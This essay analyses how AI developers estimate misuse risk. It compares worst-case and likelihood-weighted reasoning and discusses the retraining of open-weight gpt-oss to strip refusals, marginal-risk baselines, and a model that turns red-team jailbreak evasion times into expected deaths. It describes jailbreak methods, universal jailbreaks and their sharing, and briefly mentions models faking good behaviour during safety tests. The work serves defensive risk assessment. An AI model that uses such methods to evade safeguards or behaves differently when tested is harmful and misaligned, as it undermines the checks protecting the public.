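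"Mixed" in the table usually means that the developer picks a class of attacker it judges realistic and then tests hard within that class. States are the attackers developers most often leave out, at least when the concern is misuse of a model to build weapons. Research often leaves them out too. For example, GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, is about misuse by non-state actors. One reason to leave states out is that a government with its own weapons laboratories may get little uplift from a chatbot, but this argument gets weaker as models become better than the laboratories' staff.

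### When the attacker can retrain the model

Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban accounts or patch a jailbreak, and an attacker can retrain the model. In the notation used earlier, S(a) then includes any change to the weights that attacker a has the resources to make. Testing whether the released model refuses dangerous requests reveals little about what such an attacker could do with it, because the attacker will remove the refusals first.

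OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reduces the release decision to whether an attacker could retrain the larger version to reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The paper calls the attacker "realistic", while its title uses "worst-case". Both terms are accurate because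 Wallace and colleagues first decided which attackers to consider, then tried to get as much out of the model as such an attacker could.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and solve specialist problems, including some based on laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, giving it a terminal and a browser.

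The main comparison was with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols. In outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

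Retraining hardly helped with cyberattacks. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, where an attack takes a long sequence of steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. They thought a well-funded group searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

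OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. The study influenced that decision, and it is a much better test than counting refusals. But some of its choices overstate the risk. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match. They also did not retrain the rival open models, so gpt-oss looks more dangerous beside them than it would if they had been retrained too.

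Other choices could understate the risk. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets, simple tools and the absence of further pre-training, a step that might have restored biological knowledge OpenAI had filtered out. Time is a larger worry, because downloaded weights last indefinitely while a seven-figure budget buys more computing each year and retraining methods improve. The most damaging strategy in S(a) in 2025 may not be the most damaging in 2028. The finding on cyberattacks is also specific to gpt-oss, and thirteen months later OpenAI rated Astra, a closed model, Critical in the same field.

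The two questions in the model card also use different baselines. The High threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, while the question about advancing the frontier compares it with other open models already available. Under the second baseline, each of ten releases could be only a small advance over the last, and the tenth could still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to watch absolute risk as well.

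Their attacker doesn't fit neatly into one class either. The High threshold in biology is about novices, but no novice could have run this retraining. The researchers note that even assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so their result is an upper estimate of what novices could get. That estimate is sensible because one skilled person could retrain the model and post it for every novice to download.

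### The guess inside the choice of class

Worst-case reasoning applies only after someone has fixed the class of attackers, so it can't be used to justify capping the budget at seven figures, or limiting the class to people with science degrees or to three men and an insider. Adding another attacker or multiplying the budget by ten would always make the worst case worse.

A developer can avoid the question by claiming very little. "This system gives no dangerous help to novices" implies nothing about how common experts are. But somebody then has to decide whether to release the system, and experts will be able to use it too. Suppose the decision-maker relies on the claim about novices, leaves class c out, and accepts at most T expected added deaths a year. For the decision to make sense, the harm from the omitted class has to fit within that limit:

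n_c · q_c · d_c ≤ T, and therefore n_c ≤ T / (q_c · d_c)

In the invented system, T was 100 deaths a year and each attempt by an expert group added 50,000 expected deaths. Even if no other attackers added any expected deaths, leaving expert groups out would be reasonable only if they made no more than 0.002 attempts a year, or one every 500 years. The example assumed one every 50 years. Skilled teams add 10 deaths per attempt, so by the same calculation they could be left out if they made no more than ten attempts a year, and the example assumed two.

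The decision-maker might reply that stopping expert groups is the state's responsibility, just as the nuclear regulator leaves enemy armies to the state. If these groups made one attempt every 50 years, the police and intelligence services would have to stop at least nine in ten attempts, and that success rate is also a probability.

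## The case for weighting attackers by likelihood

A risk analyst would want that probability written down at the start, along with one for every other class of attacker. Engineers have to build and maintain every safeguard, and a filter that blocks weapons research will also block some students and vaccine researchers. Possible attacks are endless, so a developer with a finite budget can't guard against all of them. The analyst argues that a developer who ignores likelihood has no sound way to decide what to guard against first or when to stop.

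In the version of the invented system with a hundred times as many novices, novices account for 2,000 expected added deaths a year and expert groups for 1,000. Suppose the developer can add either a safeguard that removes all the help novices get or one that halves the help expert groups get, but not both. Someone who looks only at the worst attacker will choose the expert safeguard, because it cuts the largest harm per attempt from 50,000 deaths to 25,000, while the novice safeguard leaves that figure unchanged. But the novice safeguard would prevent 2,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 500 for the expert safeguard.

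In general, the expected number of deaths that safeguard j prevents each year is

Bⱼ = Σᵢ nᵢ · Δqᵢⱼ · dᵢ

where Δqᵢⱼ is how far the safeguard lowers the added chance of success for class i. If the safeguards don't overlap, the developer can buy them in order of Bⱼ per dollar, and stop when the next one would prevent too few deaths to justify its cost. Rough figures are often enough for this. The novice safeguard stays ahead in the example unless expert groups try more than four times as often as assumed, which would mean more than once every twelve and a half years.

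*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that AI developers should base their misuse thresholds on expected harm, so that outsiders can compare one company's limits with another's. Its method breaks cyber and biological risk into representative scenarios, separates the harm AI adds from the harm people would do anyway, and uses indicators such as benchmark scores to set the numbers in each scenario.

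### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

The standard definition of risk behind this kind of analysis came out of arguments over nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, say that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set:

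R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, …, N

Analysts still work this way. In a 2025 Hoover Institution paper, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability and consequence" to the common formula of probability times consequence, because multiplying equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. The invented system in its original form adds 1,040 expected deaths a year, and so would a system that caused an attack killing 10,400 people every ten years. Most people would live through several attacks caused by the second system and none caused by the first. To show such differences, Kaplan and Garrick plot a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of that much or more. For the invented system, the curve would show attacks killing at least 10,000 people once every 200 years on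 average, and attacks killing a million once every 1,000.

They also thought a single curve claimed too much certainty, so they drew a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. An analyst following them might write that they are 90% confident expert groups make between 0.002 and 0.2 attempts a year, rather than giving a single figure of 0.02. The expected toll from expert groups would then be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 deaths a year.

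Critics of a 1975 American reactor safety study had raised an objection that security engineers would recognise. The study analysed a finite list of accidents, and the critics were worried about the ones nobody had listed. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that the list was incomplete. They proposed adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability like any other scenario, starting from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. They added that the alternatives to building reactors have unlisted dangers too, so incompleteness alone is no reason to prefer them. But for AI, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

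Kaplan and Garrick defined probability as a degree of confidence rather than a measurable frequency. To be 63.2% confident of something is to feel as sure of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. On this view, having little data is a reason to use probability, not a reason to avoid it. This leaves open whether probability works for an opponent who reacts to the estimate.

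Kaplan and Garrick held that nobody should accept any risk in isolation. A risk is acceptable if it comes with the best available mix of costs, benefits and risks, so a large risk may be acceptable, and a small one may be unacceptable if a cheap fix would remove it. This conclusion is awkward for AI companies and regulators who want a fixed limit such as T.

### Why security measures pile up

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, reached a similar position by asking what evidence could count against a security measure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the premise that although a break-in shows a system was insecure, no observation can show that a system is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. For example, Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't prove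 the password is safe.

No evidence can refute the claim that measure X is necessary for security. The counterexample would be a secure system that lacks X, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. By contrast, one successful attack on a system that has X refutes the claim that X is sufficient. Herley worries that people infer "you need X" from "X is enough to stop this attack", and that no evidence can then correct the mistake.

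As the slide is repeated over the years, security measures accumulate. Each new attack, real or imagined, is a reason to add a measure, and nothing that happens is ever a reason to drop one. Eventually the demands can become impossible to meet. Users are told that their passwords should be random and that they should never reuse one. Herley calculates that someone with 100 accounts and passwords of ordinary strength would have to memorise 4,525 random bits to follow both rules, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. Users who can't do everything need to know what to skip, and experts can't tell them. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed widely on which advice mattered most. It is hard to see how anyone could rank all the measures when a leading expert can struggle to judge one. In the lecture version, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley adds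 that Schneier agreed in June 2009 with a proposal to stop hiding passwords behind dots as people type them, and a week later admitted he was probably wrong.

Weakening the claim to say only that a bad outcome *can* happen without X doesn't help, because that is true of anything X would have prevented and gives no information about whether the outcome will happen. Adding "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't help either, because the claim's defenders can always reply that the attackers so far weren't motivated enough.

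Herley's argument applies to only some worst-case claims about AI. "No attacker in A gets more than L from this system" is a claim that the safeguards are sufficient, and a single attacker can refute it. Herley objects to the further claim that a model without a certain classifier is unsafe. If the developer adds the classifier and a year passes without incident, nobody learns whether it was needed. The amount of waste also depends on whether the burden recurs. Herley worries little about formal proofs, which mostly take effort once, and much more about measures that burden people every day. A classifier that turns away legitimate biologists is a recurring burden, as passwords are.

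Security engineers have a good reply, and Herley sets out much of it himself. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have identical voyages until a ship sinks. An attacker may ignore one hole because another is easier to use, then turn to it when the defender closes the easier one. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a fair test of any countermeasure would need millions of users and several years. Finding no difference in outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is useless, and for mass-casualty attacks nobody would agree to wait for better evidence.

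Engineers can also say that their field corrects itself. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories and mathematical theorems, which people improve by finding counterexamples. This fits the record in machine learning, where researchers broke one defence after another and the claims became more careful. But those were claims that a defence was sufficient, which Herley already agrees are testable. Counterexamples to them can show that a defence is too weak, but not that it is excessive.

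Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, then checking whether it does. AI developers can do this better than most, because they can switch off a classifier in a test environment and measure how much more a red team of stated skill and budget can get from the model. If the team gets nothing more, that is evidence against the claim that the classifier helps against such a team. The test can rank safeguards by how well they resist that team, but ranking them by lives saved also requires an estimate of how many such attackers exist.

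So the engineers' reply defends particular safeguards against rare disasters, but it doesn't establish which ones should come first. It also counts against the risk analyst, because "expert groups try once every fifty years" is nearly as hard to refute within a career as "this classifier is necessary". Herley answers that people who reject probabilities for lack of data still end up judging which assumptions sound plausible. An analyst who writes down an annual probability of 0.02 has made the same sort of judgement, but a colleague can dispute the figure and work out what would change if it were 0.002.

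### What AI adds to existing means

Estimating the total risk from misuse is very hard, so analysts often estimate how much risk a new system adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the usual framework for doing this with AI in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which is about models whose weights anyone can download. They call the added risk marginal risk. Several of them had already advocated the idea in a policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University.

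The framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models increase this risk, estimates how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete, though they did not call them wrong. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not check whether the same information is on the internet.

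Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in two worked cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models could be tuned to depict a particular person, ran on an ordinary laptop and needed no expertise. The judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. It described early 2024, two and a half years before OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber capability, so anyone relying on it now would need to redo the analysis.

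Marginal risk is compatible with worst-case reasoning, since H(a) in a worst-case claim measures uplift. It helps the risk analyst more, because it supplies the added chance of success, which the weighted sum needs, though it doesn't supply the number of attempts. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, so they don't offer it as a complete guide to releasing a model.

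Researchers quickly took up the idea of marginal risk. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), for instance, uses it to examine each step of a cyberattack in turn. Companies took it up too, but some also considered risk relative to competitors' models, and this change has drawn most of the criticism. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen safety frameworks that AI organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred to such relative risk in some way. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. When OpenAI adopted its version of the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the policy changes had split AI safety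 experts.

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they doubt that it justifies matching a rival's weaker safeguards. Misuse would stay level only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because two models can have complementary strengths. They also point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulators do compare new systems with old ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe.

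A deeper problem is the moving baseline that Wallace and colleagues warned about. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing each model with existing ones could easily make the total risk grow exponentially. If each release raises the risk by 10%, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6. A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can make any increase look small by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed.

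These objections are sound, but most of them are about which baseline to use. A developer can compare every model with a fixed year before such systems existed, as OpenAI does when it sets its threshold for novices in biology, so that the total increase in risk is still counted. Changing the baseline doesn't answer the post's moral objection, which is that a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic isn't excused by a neighbour that is just as careless.

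### Attackers who exist mainly in papers

Some machine learning researchers have criticised worst-case thinking. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed work on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that fool a classifier. More than fifty papers on defences used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only a little. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case.

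Researchers often motivated work on adversarial examples with a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it but people notice nothing. Gilmer and colleagues replied with a photograph of a stop sign that had been knocked over. Knocking over the sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and defeats the classifier every time. Wind can also knock signs over, so the car needs a way to cope with missing signs anyway. Real attackers are not limited to subtle changes to an existing image. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind, and spammers build their images from scratch.

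*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) draws on evidence from industry. Academic attacks rely heavily on gradients, the calculations that show how to change an input to do the most damage. Presenting the work the next year, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) reported that they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They also examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about, of which there were some 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been around for decades. They concluded that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are valuable, since those attackers are more common. They also want threat models to include the attacker's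 costs.

Recent papers still make this argument. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them, with no clear reason why anyone else would. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects network intruders, still relies on the finding that no real intruder is known to have used gradients. On the other side, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests that an attacker could follow much the same strategy by making random changes and keeping the best ones. That is a reasonable assumption, but it is not evidence that criminals do so.

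The finding that attackers use simple methods offers limited reassurance about language models, because a jailbreak may take only patience and typed prompts, whereas fooling an image classifier imperceptibly takes mathematics. Human red-teamers have also beaten defences that automated attacks rarely got past. Gilmer, Apruzzese and their co-authors give good reasons to disregard attackers whose methods nobody would choose, but no reason to disregard attackers who are merely skilled.

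### Counting people who hide

Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. If someone had asked him whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said of course not. They use the example to show that risk depends on what the observer knows. It is also a warning to anyone estimating the risk of malicious acts, because whoever put the snake there intended him not to know about it.

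The phishing study has a version of this problem. Its pages came from a set that the detector had flagged as uncertain. A page tuned well enough to look harmless would have passed with high confidence and never entered that set, so the sample is poorly suited to finding the most skilled attackers. Near the end of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask again whether real attackers compute gradients, and give the cautious answer "We cannot prove it (yet)."

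Data on mass-casualty attacks are even thinner. Expert groups in the invented system made one attempt every 50 years, and leaving them out would have been reasonable only if they made at most one every 500 years. Suppose an analyst thinks these two rates are equally likely, then sees four years with no attempt. If attempts arrive independently at a steady rate λ, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). For four years, that is 92% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower, so the analyst's confidence in the lower rate rises from 50% to about 52%. Reaching 95% would take about 164 years without an attempt. This assumes that the analyst would hear of every attempt, including those that fail in private and those that the police stop and never announce.

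## A published model that turns red-team results into expected harm

There are few past attempts at misuse to count, and an analyst estimating the risk can do little about that. It is easier to study how much safeguards lower an attacker's chance of success, because a developer can pay people to attack the safeguards. But red teams report the number of jailbreaks found or hours spent, and a result of six hours can't be compared with a limit of 100 deaths a year.

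In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues published a way to convert red-team results into expected harm. They treat safeguards as delays. If getting dangerous answers out of a model takes someone so long that they would have been quicker without it, the model gives them no uplift, even if it eventually answers every question and many security engineers would call its safeguards broken.

The paper's example is a hypothetical developer that runs its model on its own servers. Without safeguards, the model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer trains the model to refuse, checks users' identities, screens requests and answers with classifiers, and bans people who keep trying to misuse the model. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might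 pay. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

### Measuring the delay

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer each one, and they can reword a request, break it into parts, or start with whichever looks easiest. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this plot a safeguard evasion cost curve.

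Account bans would disrupt this test, so instead of banning red-teamers, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't try.

Patching also needs an adjustment, because a red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could run through the whole list of requests before the next daily update. Experts in the example judge that a real novice has no use for more than three answers a day, so the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

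The developer then combines the curves and extends them, since some attackers will keep going for longer than the test did.

### From delay to deaths

The rest of the model describes the attackers. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, n, the deaths caused by each success, d, and f(t), the spread of time that people are willing to invest. They also estimate the chance of success after t days of work, as p_none(t) for someone without the AI system and p_open(t) for someone with an unprotected version. The red-team results give p_safe(t), the same curve for the system with its safeguards. Risk is then the chance of success, averaged over the time people invest, times the number of attempts and the deaths per success:

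R_none = n · d · ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_open = n · d · ∫ p_open(t) f(t) dt

R_safe = n · d · ∫ p_safe(t) f(t) dt

Uplift = R_safe − R_none

The published equation for R_none mistakenly uses the curve for unprotected AI. The paper's definitions call for the no-AI curve, which is shown above. As printed, the equation would make uplift negative for any safeguard that slowed attackers at all.

The remaining step is to get p_safe from the evasion curve:

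p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

An attacker makes Q requests per day of an unprotected model, so r requests take r/Q days. Evading safeguards to get all r requests answered takes an extra E(r) days, so an attacker facing safeguards needs r/Q + E(r) days to make the same progress.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose novices make 10 attempts a year and each success kills 10,000 people. The attacker works for 40 days in 80% of attempts and 100 days in the other 20%, for an average of 52 days. Each day adds 0.00002 to the chance of success without AI and 0.0001 with unprotected AI. Expected deaths without AI are then 10 × 10,000 × 0.00002 × 52, or 104 a year.

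If attackers make five requests a day, each request takes a fifth of a day, or about an hour and a half of an eight-hour day. Safeguards that add the same amount of time to each request double the time needed.

| Situation | Chance of success, 40 days | Chance of success, 100 days | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.08% | 0.2% | 104 | – |
| Unprotected AI | 0.4% | 1% | 520 | 416 |
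| Safeguards double the time | 0.2% | 0.5% | 260 | 156 |
| Safeguards take five times as long | 0.08% | 0.2% | 104 | 0 |
| A universal jailbreak removes the delay | 0.4% | 1% | 520 | 416 |

Beyond five times, the equations give a negative uplift, which would mean the system saves lives. But attackers would stop using it, so the developer should count the uplift as zero.

The figure of 156 is proportional to the guesses for n and d. With one attempt a year it would be about 16, and with 100 it would be 1,560. The zero at five times is much more robust, because it holds for any number of attackers and, with these straight-line curves, for any amount of patience. A developer who could show that much delay wouldn't need to know how many novices want to cause mass deaths. Similarly, a cryptographer doesn't need to know how many people want to break a cipher if each has only a tiny chance of succeeding.

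A delay that recurs with every request reduces expected harm far more than one the attacker faces only once. Davies (2025), a co-author of the safety case, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though every system tested was still jailbroken. The AI Security Institute (AISI), where Davies works, found a similar change, a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart.

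In the invented example, an attacker who spends seven hours on a jailbreak once and then asks freely loses less than a day. Uplift falls only from 416 to about 407. If daily patching forces the attacker to spend seven hours of every eight-hour day on a new jailbreak, the work takes eight times as long and the model is no use to them. The hours needed to find a first jailbreak therefore say little about risk until somebody measures how long it keeps working. (They are also hours of expert work, and a novice would presumably need more.)

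### Where worst-case reasoning comes in

The final figure is an average over attackers, but Clymer and colleagues use worst-case reasoning in many of the steps that lead to it. The developer hires skilled red-teamers, pays them for success, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and doesn't let any of them hold shares in the company. Red-teamers can also go after the easiest answers, while someone trying to cause harm needs particular answers in a particular order.

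There is some evidence that such people are better at this than the public. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that ordinary users' jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. But simple jailbreaks can work, and presumably few of those users were planning to spend 40 days on a crime.

A red team can be better than novices on average without being better than every novice, and the spread of evasion times matters. Suppose half the red team gets through with no delay and the other half takes three times as long. The average time doubles, which would suggest an uplift of 156. But the first half in effect faces an unprotected system, so the true figure is about 243. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by using the whole distribution of evasion times. A developer who simplified their method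 by using the mean would reintroduce it.

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. This is easy to accept for the assumption that attackers benefit from only a fixed number of requests per day, because the developer can set the number high, but harder for some of the others.

One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. A useful AI system might lead more people to try. If it raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15 in the invented example, with safeguards that double the time, the true uplift would be 286. Entering 15 attempts from the start gives only 234, because the formula then also counts the five extra attempts in the world without AI. So even a deliberately high guess for n can produce an answer that is too low.

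Another assumption is that attackers will make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected AI model, and simply take longer. An adaptive attacker would change their requests. Suppose a task takes five days without AI, or one day and five requests with an unprotected AI model. One hard step takes four of the five days unaided, but only a fifth of a day and a single request with the AI model. If safeguards add 0.8 of a day to each request, completing the task with all five requests takes five days, so the published model estimates no uplift. An attacker who asks only about the hard step finishes it in one day and does the rest unaided in another, for a total of two days. If all the work were like this, the uplift would be 156 deaths a year instead of zero.

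A red team told to fulfil as many requests as possible wouldn't reveal this, because it measures how long each request takes, not which requests are worth the effort. To account for this, the developer could ask experts how much each request helps, then search for the attacker's best mix of AI and unaided work. A worst-case claim requires the same search for the most damaging strategy.

The case also assumes that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the tests. In 2025, part of the argument for this was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to check that again for each new model.

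### A sudden collapse of the safeguards

The calculation so far assumes that safeguards keep working. Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if the safeguards fail all at once. In the simulation, novices begin attempts on random days, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears and stays available. From then on, everyone works at the speed of someone with unprotected AI, and those already partway through an attempt keep their progress.

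In the invented example, an attacker might be 20 days into a 40-day attempt when the jailbreak appears. Safeguards have doubled the time the work takes, so the attacker has done 10 days' worth and does another 20 days' worth at full speed. Their chance of success is 0.3%, compared with 0.2% if the safeguards had held and 0.4% with no safeguards.

The risk climbs gradually because attempts take time. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, it takes three months to reach the limit. The developer has promised to respond within one month of seeing that the risk may exceed the limit, which is soon enough on these figures. It would fix the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the model.

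Both periods depend on the inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary. Most attackers in the invented example stop after 40 days, which makes the risk rise faster. If the limit were an uplift of 200 deaths a year, the annual rate would pass it in under nine days and reach 306 after 30 days. If the developer restored the safeguards on day 30, the collapse would add about 21 expected deaths to the year's 156, keeping the total under the limit. But the developer would have broken any promise never to let the rate exceed 200.

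The two periods also start at different times, the three months when the jailbreak appears and the one month when the developer notices the danger. If an attacker finds a jailbreak and tells nobody, the two-month difference could pass before the developer notices. For this reason, the developer keeps the red team working after release and has it search social media and black markets for new methods.

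The simulation assumes that a model whose safeguards have failed is as useful to an attacker as one that never had any. This overstates the model's usefulness when a jailbreak makes its answers worse, as some do by burying the question in a code or an elaborate story. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when given the most time for reasoning. The best attack on deployed classifiers, which uses automated trial and error to find text that gets past them, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

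Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that safety cases shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. Assuming that a jailbroken model keeps its full ability is therefore close to realistic for questions with short answers, but it may overstate the risk for longer work. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average.

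The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. Someone who had given up might well try again after hearing that a famous model had been jailbroken, so this assumption could also make the risk look too low.

### When attackers share jailbreaks

The uplift model treats every attempt as independent of the others. An expected total doesn't need this assumption, because averages add up whether or not the attempts are linked. Linked attempts are a problem for the evasion curves, though, because the curves measure how long each person takes to get past the safeguards, and once somebody posts a working jailbreak, nobody else has to spend that time.

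Suppose again that safeguards double the time, and that each of the year's ten attackers also has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak on 1 January. If they all keep their discoveries to themselves, expected uplift is 0.9 × 156 + 0.1 × 416 = 182 deaths. If anyone who finds one posts it immediately, the chance that all ten have it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and expected uplift rises to 325 deaths. The attackers are equally skilled and determined in both cases. Hobbyists who look for jailbreaks and post them would push the figure closer to 416, even though they don't want to hurt anyone.

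Only a very large red team can measure this properly, because the risk depends on how soon the first person in a huge crowd succeeds and talks about it. Testing fifty people and averaging their times measures how long a typical person takes. For crimes that succeed more often than mass murder, such as fraud, sharing would also cluster the successes, so an analyst who assumed they were independent would underestimate the harm a bad year could bring.

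People do share jailbreaks. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked online communities and traced 42.9% of newly seen jailbreaks to Discord, a chat service. It warns that defenders who watch only formal repositories discover attacks after a community has already refined them. But most of the jailbreaks in circulation work poorly. Those from Discord worked 2.8% of the time, and those from Reddit and GitHub worked less often.

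Timm and colleagues give one reason for this. Developers patch jailbreaks that have circulated widely, so a copied prompt tends to fail, while the idea behind it still works in a new form. They gathered 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, rewrote them and tested combinations. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one field, compared with 385 of 500 that experts had put together. Sharing therefore gives everyone good ideas, but using them well still takes some skill, so the figure for most novices probably lies between the 182 and the 325 of the invented example.

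Clymer and colleagues know that users will share jailbreaks. They account for this with the continuing red-team search and the simulated collapse, but keep the independence assumption in their equations. This can work if the developer sees a new jailbreak soon after novices do. But the pre-release estimate holds only until users start sharing an effective jailbreak.

Blocked attackers can also switch to another company's model, but the equations include only one AI system. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an equally capable rival is that easy to break, the risk curve without the developer's system is already similar to p_open, and R_none is nearer 520 than 104. The developer's uplift then appears to be zero whatever its safeguards do, which is the moving-baseline problem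 again. Using the no-AI curve as the baseline still counts the full 416.

### Limits of the model

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They advise caution when a decision depends on the model's details. In their view, making every input conservative doesn't solve this problem, because a developer whose estimates are always alarming will end up "crying wolf" and taking on unnecessary burdens. Their interactive online version lets readers change the inputs and see which ones matter.

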